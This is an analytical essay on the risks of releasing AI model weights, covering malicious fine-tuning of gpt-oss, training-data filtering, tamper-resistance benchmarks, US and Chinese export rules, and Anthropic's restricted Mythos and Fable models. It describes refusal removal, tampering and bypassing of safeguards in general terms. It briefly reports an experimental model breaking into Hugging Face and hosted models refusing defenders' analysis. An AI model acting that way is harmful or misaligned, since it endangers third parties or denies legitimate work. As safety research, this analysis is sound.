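OpenAI, which sells some of the strongest closed models, published the weights of two models called gpt-oss in August 2025. Before the release, its researchers trained a copy of the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They wanted to know what an attacker could do with the downloaded weights.

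Releasing a model's weights ends the delay for a skill only if the weights contain that skill or someone can easily add it. If a developer could release a model that reasons and codes well but contains no useful information about biological weapons, everyone would get the model, and the delay would continue for skills related to those weapons.

### Training a model for harm before release

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often a model refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that refusal rates describe only the model as released, which an attacker can retrain. They instead use *malicious fine-tuning*, in which the developer retrains the model as an attacker might before releasing it. They assumed the attacker would have skilled staff and at least a million dollars' worth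 of chip time, but could not have built gpt-oss from scratch.

The team first trained the model to stop refusing. Afterwards the model refused almost no unsafe requests and did as well as before on general benchmarks, so refusals offer little protection once the weights are public. The team then trained it separately for biology and hacking. The biology training used specialist data and taught the model to research questions with a web browser. The hacking training used 264 challenges from contests in which players break into prepared programs.

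OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Its main yardstick was o3, a closed model it had rated below High in both biology and hacking. In biology, it also compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The table shows how the maliciously trained gpt-oss did.

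| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how (multiple choice) | one point better | about level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | worse | slightly better than R1-0528 |
| Long answers on the stages of making a biological weapon | worse | level with all three |
| Troubleshooting 52 unpublished protocols | worse | clearly better |
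| Four tests by the non-profit SecureBio (average) | about level | 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 |
| Professional hacking contests | worse | not compared |
| Five simulated networks | neither solved any without hints | not compared |

The biology scores rose mostly because the model no longer refused and could use a browser. It still fell short of human experts at finding errors in protocols. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the best open and closed models came within five points of the expert level on the know-how test. It puts gpt-oss 1.2 points behind OpenAI's closed model, while Wallace and colleagues put their retrained version one point ahead, so the two were practically level in both comparisons.

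Training the model for hacking raised its score on professional contests by less than the margin of error, and none of the other methods Wallace and colleagues tried added more than four percentage points. They estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three quarters of the professional ones. An attacker searching open-source code on their own machines could make that many attempts, but doing so on a live network would probably get them detected.

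### Why OpenAI thought the release acceptable

OpenAI gave two arguments for releasing the weights. First, even after malicious training, gpt-oss was on average no better than o3, which was itself below OpenAI's High capability threshold. Second, on most of the biology tests, some open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released, so the release added little to what anyone could already download.

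The second comparison, if anything, overestimated what gpt-oss added. OpenAI did not give the Chinese models the same malicious training, so it underestimated what an attacker could do with them.

The first argument is weaker, because an attacker may find better methods than OpenAI's. Wallace and colleagues admit that their training dataset was small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They also gave the model only simple tools and did not try restoring the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out before training. The improvement from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, which share the same base model, shows how much different training can add. A test before release shows only how capable the model becomes with the methods the developer tried, and attackers can keep the weights until they have better methods.

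In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that the model flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It cannot correct a mistake in gpt-oss-120b this way, because withdrawing the model would leave every existing copy in use. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that users were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month.

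The release shortened the delay for biology at o3's level. OpenAI's customers had been able to use o3 since April 2025, and from August anyone with the assumed budget and skills could build a rough equivalent, a delay of less than four months unless another open-weight model had already shortened it. But OpenAI assessed that the release did not provide the more dangerous skill that defines High. OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed product from July 2025, as its first model to reach that level in biology.

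### How small steps add up

A release's *marginal risk* is the risk it adds beyond that of existing models. Judging a release by this measure makes sense for a skill that open-weight models already have, because one more model with the same skill does not change who can get it. The method works badly for skills that no open-weight model has yet.

Suppose developers accept any release that beats the best open-weight model by no more than *m* points on some test. If that model now scores *S* and the skill becomes dangerous at *T*, open-weight models get there after

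$$n = \frac{T - S}{m}$$

releases, every one of which was acceptable by this standard. With 20 points to go and 4 points per release, it takes five. At the pace of Chinese releases in 2026, that might mean about half a year.

The actual steps in 2026 were larger than four points, but even a small rise in an average score can hide the end of the delay for a particular skill. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 by eight points on ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome, and a reviewer who looked only at that difference might have accepted the release. But K3 was also the first open-weight model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network.

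Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could bring open-weight models to High or beyond without any single large step, and say developers should also consider absolute risk. OpenAI did this in its comparison with o3. But an absolute limit binds only the developer that adopts it. Once a competitor publishes a model above the limit, even a cautious developer can argue that its own release adds almost no risk.

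The same difficulty appears in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI wrote with Zhipu. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn that small increases in risk can compound, and tell developers to review their threshold for release periodically. But they also scale testing to a model's distance from the closed frontier, with only light measures for models well below it. That distance is a suitable measure for preserving a lead but the wrong one for a fixed capability, since a model that can break into a company network does not become harmless when a closed model gets better at it. It may become less dangerous if defenders have used the time to repair their systems, which the framework allows for by including society's resilience in the threshold.

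### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model so that there is none to recover. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology sources. The halving had no noticeable effect. OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained on the full amount, did about as well as gpt-oss on general tests and no better in biology. This is weak evidence about thorough filtering, because a model trained on half of the available textbooks probably still learns most of the facts.

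O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep dangerous material out of the training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Their strictest filter discarded any document that contained two or more terms from a list drawn from texts on dual-use biology, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training set. A milder version had a small model recheck some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones, and it used less than 1% of the compute spent on training.

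The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about dangerous biology when they had to rate each possible answer separately. Filtering did not lower their general scores. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing subject with up to 10,000 training steps (adjustments of the weights) on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after initial training.

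The attack was small, using about one token for every 1,800 in the original training and taking 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost around $100 at $3 per chip-hour. Chip controls do nothing to prevent training on this scale, and anyone who can run it can probably run ten times as much. O'Brien and colleagues think that suitable text would be harder to get than computing power. The benchmark from which they took their material, including its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make, and it uses fairly harmless substitutes for the dangerous facts. A criminal group might struggle to assemble the dangerous text, but a government with its own biologists would not.

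The defence failed when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt. The filtered models did well on 1,000 questions that came with a passage containing the answer. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of dangerous topics, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and a prompt containing the information.

How much this failure matters depends on who is using the model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document could simply read it, so the model adds little. Casper and colleagues suspect that a model trained in a subject would be better at finding the right documents, as human experts are, but they know of no direct test of this in large models.

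It is also uncertain whether the results hold for frontier models. The experimental models were small and could not compete with good models of the same size, and the tests covered factual knowledge rather than laboratory work. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, which is somewhat encouraging. But larger models also get better at inferring things from their training text, and Casper and colleagues say nobody can yet predict which abilities a large model will acquire from harmless text.

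### Safeguards added after training

Filtering requires a developer to decide what to leave out before an expensive training run. It would be more convenient to train a finished model so that others could not easily undo its safeguards. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for doing this and often report that they withstand thousands of steps of hostile training. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers tested the methods, the best withstood only several hundred steps.

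*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test so far. It tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, including five with special defences, and searched for the most effective settings in each case. It rated compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 1, and counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test. Every model reached a compliance rating of at least 0.74.

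A defence called TAR lowered the worst result by 0.12, but it also made the model much less capable. Before any attack, the defended model scored about 0.18 on the general test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended original. Few people would want to publish or use a model this damaged. Some defences did better against deliberately weakened attacks. One cut a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, which might be enough to stop accidental damage or a careless attacker.

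Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion, were just as vulnerable. Hossain and colleagues tested whether models kept refusing. A model that refuses still has the ability, and an attacker only has to make it comply. The results therefore do not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, where the model had little dangerous knowledge.

### Facts can be withheld more easily than skills

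Filtering out toxic text did not reliably make models harder to turn toxic, and some became easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better for scientific knowledge because it consists of precise facts found in a small share of documents. A model can produce an insult without having read any particular text, but it cannot easily guess an experimental result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that filtering works better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

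Hacking depends partly on facts, such as how a particular program manages memory, but mostly on general skills such as reading code, forming a plan and noticing when the plan has failed. When gpt-oss failed at hacking, the cause was usually a weakness in these general skills. It wasted time on slow commands, misread its tools' output and gave up on promising approaches too early. A developer that trains its next model to be a better programming agent will fix many of these weaknesses without using any hacking examples. This also fits Anthropic's claim that a student model can pick up hacking ability from exchanges that hardly mention hacking.

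To prevent a model from learning to hack, a developer might therefore have to remove much of what makes it useful for programming. The developer could leave out descriptions of known attacks, but defenders use those too, and a capable agent can look them up. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive from defensive hacking as an unsolved problem. No experiment described here tried this kind of filtering, so the conclusion is inferred from how these models fail. Filtering currently looks like a plausible way to preserve some of the delay in biology, but a poor way to do so in hacking.

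Biology also requires skill, such as reasoning about why an experiment failed, but *Deep Ignorance* tested only factual knowledge. Filtering probably reduces a model's usefulness more for a novice, who needs to be told what to do, than for a trained biologist, who can supply the missing facts and use the model's general reasoning.

### What Chinese developers do

Only the developer can filter a model's training data, and it must do so before training, so a foreign government cannot add the protection after downloading the weights. Filtering by one developer also achieves little if another publishes an equally capable model without it. Since Chinese laboratories publish the strongest open-weight models, the delay in biology depends heavily on what they do.

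Chinese developers reported little about their safeguards in 2025. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of the ten developers whose 2025 models had been downloaded most. Alibaba's report on Qwen3 had one to three sentences on filtering data for safety. DeepSeek's report on R1 and Zhipu's on GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five kinds of safeguard in the survey, which included data filtering, tampering tests and staged release. Western companies did only somewhat better. Google also wrote one to three sentences about filtering for Gemma 3, and only OpenAI reported tampering tests before release. Developers may have done more than they reported, and the survey did not check whether any of the measures worked.

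By November 2026 Zhipu was recommending much stricter practice. The framework it wrote with Concordia AI (Tse et al.) calls tests of worst-case malicious fine-tuning necessary before releasing weights, and describes data filtering as one of the most durable defences. It also advises developers to treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, since they can't monitor its users. The framework is voluntary, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba did not co-write it. It mostly describes what developers should do, so it is unclear how far Zhipu follows the advice in its own training.

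They do describe one measure that Zhipu took with GLM-5.3. Zhipu first let selected security companies test the model, then gave other users access through the API, and published the weights last. A staged release lets defenders work with a model before attackers can run it privately. Unlike filtering, it works as well for hacking as for biology.

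## US and Chinese rules on publishing model weights

Zhipu decided for itself when to publish GLM-5.3's weights. A government could take that decision away from developers, but American and Chinese companies were still publishing weights in December 2026. The first US export rule for weights, issued in January 2025, did not apply to weights that developers had already published.

### What the AI Diffusion Rule controlled

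The US Commerce Department's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, dealt mostly with chips but also restricted exports of model weights. Exporters would need a licence from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security to send abroad the weights of any closed model trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, and the bureau would normally refuse. The rule made an exception for recipients based in the United States or 18 allied countries, if they took certain security measures and kept the weights out of China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The licence requirement also covered weights that foreign laboratories trained on chips subject to US export rules.

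The bureau argued that weights are easy to copy, so one leak could spread them worldwide, and a terrorist group that obtained them might keep the model's abilities permanently. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ because weaker models were already stored in many countries and available from foreign developers. Government experts expected models above that level to make dangerous activities much easier.

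Published weights were exempt whatever their size. The bureau also exempted closed models that were less capable than the best published one, which in effect made the threshold

$$\text{threshold} = \max(10^{26},\ C_{\text{open}})$$

Here *C*_open is the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best model with published weights, judged by average score on common benchmarks. If matching that model took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would no longer need a licence. The bureau reasoned that nobody would have reason to steal a closed model's weights when a better model was free to download.

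The rule could therefore help preserve an American lead, but it stopped protecting any given capability once someone published the weights of a model that had it. By then, requiring a licence would not have restricted access to that capability anyway.

Comparing models by average ability could also remove protection too early. A closed model trained mainly for virology might fall below the raised threshold even if it were the only model with some dangerous skill.

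Training compute is also an unreliable guide to capability. GPT-5 took about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the speculative estimate quoted earlier, so the rule would not have covered it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP in January 2025 would take about 10²⁵ two years later, and a new closed model with that capability would not need a licence. The bureau called compute a reasonable proxy and said it would consider better measures.

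Companies could also train a published model further without needing a licence for the result. The allowance was at least 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about twice the estimated total compute for DeepSeek V4-Pro. That is probably enough to add serious hacking ability, judging by how much further training improved GLM-5.2.

The rule placed no new restrictions on API access, so a foreign laboratory could still buy a controlled model's answers and train a student model on them. The bureau counted the operations used in training but not those used to collect training data, so a student trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would apparently have stayed below the threshold even if its teacher was a controlled model.

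### Why published weights stayed exempt

In May 2024 a bipartisan group in Congress proposed giving the Commerce Department express authority over the export of open models, which was much harder to control under existing law than the export of closed models, according to Zonebourse's *Les législateurs américains dévoilent un projet de loi*. Congress did not pass the bill. When it was proposed, Chinese developers relied heavily on American releases. Chinese state media had quoted the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as saying that most Chinese models were built on Meta's Llama.

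In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor the risks of open weights rather than restrict them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, in the same department, followed that advice in the Diffusion Rule. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and it judged the best open-weight models weaker than the best closed ones. It thought the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for the time being. Small companies had used them to build translation software, for example, and independent researchers could study the models' dangers and develop defences.

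This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the bureau's case for controlling closed weights. The bureau would normally refuse a licence because one leak could be permanent, yet publication gives the weights to everyone at once. The two positions are compatible only while published models lack the dangerous skills, and the bureau's comparison with the most advanced closed models did not establish that they lack them.

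*The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that the exemption gave developers in countries outside the allied group a reason to publish their weights, since doing so freed the weights from US control. CSIS feared that these countries would turn to open models and that China, which published the most, would lead an alternative to American AI.

CSIS puts the chip allowance for most middle-tier countries at about 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027. At 40% of peak speed, that many chips would finish a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about two months, so a country that pooled its whole allowance could have trained a model above the threshold. But few developers would publish their best model just to avoid a licence, because they would give up much of the income from selling access.

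In May 2025, just before exporters had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, so the incentive never had time to work. In July the White House published its AI Action Plan, which encouraged open-weight releases as a way to spread American technology abroad and left the decision to publish to developers.

### American proposals in 2026

By 2026 American companies were relying on Chinese releases. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August, 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models cost up to 30 times as much per token. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

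Most American proposals that year therefore concerned Chinese models. Senior officials discussed sanctions on their developers, a trade blacklist and a ban on US cloud companies doing business with them, according to a New York Times report cited in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. After the industry protested, officials set these measures aside and turned to making American models more competitive. In the autumn they considered requiring US companies to disclose which Chinese models they used, according to a Reuters report in Hindustan Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

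In November the Republican chairmen of two House committees recommended barring Chinese models from federal systems and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

Restrictions on American use of Chinese models do not lengthen the delay, because an attacker abroad can still download the weights. The restrictions may protect an American company from a flawed or manipulated model. Sanctions or a cloud ban might slow a Chinese developer's next model by reducing its income or its access to computing power.

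The closest proposal to a restriction on American releases came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called for mandatory government safety reviews of both open and closed models. The White House chose a voluntary programme for testing advanced models before release. On 4 August officials told companies that the programme would not cover open-weight models, including Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that exempt models might have to be tested later if their abilities improved sharply.

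The government had been much stricter with closed models. In June the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use two of Anthropic's hosted models (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

Other proposals would increase the number of American releases. In September Congress advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which promotes American open models and would have the government publicise the risks of foreign ones, according to *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. In October the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposed exempting American laboratories from antitrust law so that they could cooperate against security threats and distillation. In return, the laboratories would publish capable models on a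 regular schedule after independent risk evaluations.

By December 2026, restrictions on American releases were not prominent in the Washington debate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes an effort to add stricter chip controls to the annual defence bill, and a business group that wanted the government to have the power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. That power might cover publishing weights, depending on how Congress defined deployment. Democrats had won both houses in the November elections, so the proposals could change considerably in 2027.

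A law against publishing weights might also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends that any licensing system include free speech protections either way.

### What might lead Beijing to limit releases

*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) reports that as of August 2026 the Chinese government had not barred open-weight releases, although it could easily do so. Evidently officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 too dangerous to publish. In a speech that July, Xi Jinping encouraged openness but also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford University, concludes that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control.

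Open releases bring Chinese companies attention, investment and talent, and put Chinese technology into products around the world. They also help developers that lack the chips to serve many users while training their next model, because other companies can run the released model for those users. Chip controls may therefore encourage open releases, which shorten the delay the controls impose.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead China to ban the publication of model weights, since the government already monitors online activity closely. He finds cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible reason, though officials would probably consider who had the expertise and resources to use a model as well as what it could do. A demonstration that a model could help design a pathogen might also change their minds. Even then, they might require developers to filter training data or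 add other safeguards instead of banning publication.

Chinese experts told Webster that American laboratories would probably run into any new danger first, because the best Chinese open models were about six months behind theirs. Beijing might expect to have time to stop a Chinese release after an American incident. That expectation depends on the lag staying that long and on American companies disclosing what went wrong.

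Companies may close their models for commercial reasons too. Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API. Webster thinks this was probably because Alibaba has a large cloud business to promote. With Qwen 3.8, it resumed publishing its largest models and sought a share of revenue from companies that host them. Alibaba reversed its decision within a few months, which suggests that a voluntary halt is a poor predictor of how long a capability will stay closed.

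### Reasons for and against limits

The main reasons to restrict publishing model weights are that nobody can undo it and that it gives the model's capabilities at once to every actor that export controls target. This argument is strong for a capability that no published model has yet, but not once a laboratory has published a model with that capability.

Opponents reply that a limit in one country does not stop releases elsewhere, and warn that it could harm research and defence. In July 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hosted models blocked Hugging Face's attempt to analyse the attack, so the company ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*.

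The incident shows that refusals can hinder defenders. One solution is to give defenders access to a closed model that does not refuse, but this is less helpful to small organisations, which may struggle to prove they are defenders, and to researchers who need to examine or modify the weights.

Another objection is that if American developers stop publishing weights, companies will build on Chinese models. The OpenRouter figures show that many already do, although its customers may not be typical and the data exclude companies that run models themselves. Even if the objection is right, it concerns an American lead in adoption, not the delay before a hostile actor gets a particular skill.

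*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority. Ordinary users might well switch to them, but an attacker would still choose whichever published model helped most.

Many participants in this debate have money at stake. Nvidia, which sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft, which hosts the models, signed a public letter in July defending open models. OpenAI and Anthropic, which face cheaper Chinese competition, reportedly lobbied in private for limits on it, although OpenAI later signed an open letter against regulating open-weight models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. These financial interests are a reason to check the companies' factual claims, but they are not evidence of whether a limit would work.

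### How much delay a national limit would add

A national limit delays a capability only until a laboratory outside the country publishes it. Suppose that the best publisher in the country trails the frontier by *L*_in days and the best publisher elsewhere by *L*_out. The limit then gains

$$\text{gain} = \max(0,\ L_{\text{out}} - L_{\text{in}})$$

In December 2026, Raschka put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The table assumes that these were the best Chinese and American open-weight models, and that no other country had a better one.

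| Developers that stop publishing | First to publish the capability | Wait for weights | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | Moonshot | 93 days | none |
| American | Moonshot | 93 days | none |
| Chinese | Amazon | 177 days | 84 days |
| American and Chinese | a developer elsewhere | 177 days or more | 84 days or more |

These lags are only a rough guide to any one dangerous skill. But unless American open-weight models are ahead at that skill, a US limit on American releases gains nothing. The limit would have an effect if an American laboratory published a frontier model on the day it appeared. *L*_in would then be zero, and the limit would preserve a lag of 93 days, or four to seven months for hacking if AISI's figure still held. A US limit is therefore best understood as insurance against American companies changing their business plans.

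The Manhattan Institute's scheme could shorten that delay. The institute calls for releases strong enough to beat the Chinese alternatives but safe enough to publish, and acknowledges that this range may be narrow. A model could beat its Chinese rivals at translation or customer service without adding a dangerous skill, but that would be harder for programming, where the same general abilities help with hacking.

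The short interval between GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 suggests that limiting a single Chinese company's releases would gain only weeks. If all Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, the gain could be larger or smaller than 84 days. Developers elsewhere have built on Chinese weights and might progress more slowly without them, which would increase the gain. But companies that now use Chinese models would need a replacement, which would give American developers a stronger commercial reason to publish and could reduce the gain.

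A Chinese ban on publishing model weights would also do little to delay the Chinese state, the main target of US chip controls. The laboratories would still have the models, and the government could presumably get access to them. The extra months of delay would apply to criminals, terrorist groups and other governments.

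## Claude Mythos and Fable: holding back access to the strongest models

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most advanced model, but did not make it generally available. Only a group of large technology and security companies could use it, through Anthropic's Project Glasswing programme. Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune that Anthropic worried the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Anthropic wanted these companies to use the model to strengthen critical systems.

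Anthropic does not publish its weights, so the rules on publication do not apply to Mythos. A rival can still distil a closed model, but only if it can send the model questions. Copying therefore cannot begin until the developer opens access, and the terms of access affect which skills a rival can copy.

### From Project Glasswing to the return of Fable

Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model similar to Opus 4.6, but Anthropic claimed it was so good at security research that the software industry needed time to prepare. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the programmer Willison (2026) reported that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic later extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

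On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a successor, Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners and Fable 5 for the public. According to Anthropic, both use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger *classifiers*, separate AI systems that look for misuse. When a classifier detects a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user receives a notice.

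At 5:21 pm on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic offers Mythos Preview to Glasswing partners | 0 |
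| 9 June | Fable 5 goes on public sale, and Glasswing partners get Mythos 5 | 63 |
| 12 June | Commerce restricts both models, and Anthropic suspends them | 66 |
| 26 June | Commerce lets some trusted partners use Mythos 5 | 80 |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models | 84 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | 85 |

The exemption of 26 June also covered foreign employees of Anthropic and the partners, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The partners were US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. When Commerce lifted the controls four days later, it cited Anthropic's promises to report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models and work with the government on future releases. Cybersecurity News (2026) adds that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if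 Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

### Whether using a model is an export

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Earlier controls had covered chips and, briefly, model weights. Customers who prompt a model receive only its answers, but those are enough for distillation. The order was therefore the first US export control to restrict the access that distillation relies on.

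Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. These letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. Commerce had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that the letter cited. One lets the government set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other concerns military-intelligence uses by specified countries, including China and Russia. The order, however, applied to foreigners from every country and didn't mention any such use.

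Neither provision settles whether a model's reply is an export. US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a *deemed export* to that person's home country. Weights clearly count as technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers, and few people outside the company could be said to receive them. The Commerce Department has traditionally classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law did not cover it.

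Commerce could answer that distillation makes giving access to a model equivalent to releasing it, since a rival with enough of the model's answers can rebuild much of what it can do. The Harvard essay compares this with *object code*, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule exempts object code, even though engineers can laboriously work back from it to the source code.

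The comparison is imperfect because distilling a skill can be cheap and fast. But the student model never gets the teacher's weights or design, so it is hard to say that the developer has released its technology. The essay calls the legal basis novel and uncertain, while Rozenshtein finds it at least plausible on its face. A company sued over the order on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted it.

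### What the suspension could delay

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the method made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

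Anthropic tested other models on the same flaws. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find them, and every model tested, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit. If so, suspending Fable did not delay China's access to the skill described in Amazon's report, because Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, already had it.

Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in that result. It also reports that CAISI tested Fable's safeguards before and after the repair and found them extraordinarily strong. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks. But Britain's AISI had made progress towards one in a short test before the launch, so officials had some reason to expect a more serious bypass later.

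The White House may also have been worried about copying. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* says the fear was of distillation, and notes that the account has a single source. In September Anthropic wrote that it had seen no attempts to distil either Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, though that doesn't rule out unauthorised use for some other purpose.

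The suspension cut off copiers' access to Fable for 19 days, but Anthropic's other models stayed on sale. These included Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which Alibaba targeted from May to July in the largest copying campaign Anthropic has reported.

Whether Moonshot used Fable to train Kimi K3 is disputed, but the dates also support Lambert's view that Fable came too late to matter much. When Moonshot opened K3 to users on 16 July, Fable had been on sale for about 18 days, three in June and fifteen in July. Moonshot could have collected a lot of data in that time, but it would have had little time left to train and test a model of 2.8 trillion parameters.

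### How much delay restricted access gained

For general abilities, such as programming, Anthropic's restriction delayed the start of copying by 63 days, from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the release of Fable. The suspension extended this to 85 days, apart from the three days when Fable was on sale. The full delay also includes the time when only Anthropic had the model, which must have been at least a few weeks, since Mythos Preview had already found thousands of flaws by 7 April.

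The wait also includes the time a rival needs to copy the model. Collecting answers can take days, but the rival then has to train and test its own model. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 and announced GLM-5.3, which has the same base, 59 days later, so two months is a reasonable guess for a full round of further training. On that guess, a rival could have copied Fable's general abilities about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, or nearly five months counting the suspension.

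Hacking is a different case, because Anthropic never sold this skill to the public without safeguards. But GLM-5.3 roughly equalled Mythos Preview at exploiting flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, and Zhipu announced it on 14 August, 129 days after Mythos Preview. If copying takes *k* days and Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview openly from the start, a rival would have had the skill after *k* days. Restricting access therefore gained

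$$\text{gain} = 129 - k$$

| Assumed time to copy | Rival has the skill if Mythos is on open sale | Rival has the skill as things happened | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | day 30 | day 129 | 99 days |
| 60 days | day 60 | day 129 | 69 days |
| 90 days | day 90 | day 129 | 39 days |

So the restriction probably gained six weeks to three months for exploit building. It may have gained more for complete network attacks, where other testers found GLM-5.3 further behind the frontier. The estimate is rough, partly because Zhipu must have had the finished model for some time before announcing it.

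In Lawfare, Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. GLM-5.3 supports their argument, and it also shows that a rival can match one of the best American model's skills without access to that model. But a restriction that only delays the spread can still be worthwhile if defenders use the extra weeks to repair their systems.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, suggest that the immediate problem may be that frontier models find software flaws faster than organisations can fix them. A two-month head start doesn't help a hospital that takes six months to install an update. Project Glasswing is most useful where one company can repair software for everybody, as a browser developer can with automatic updates.

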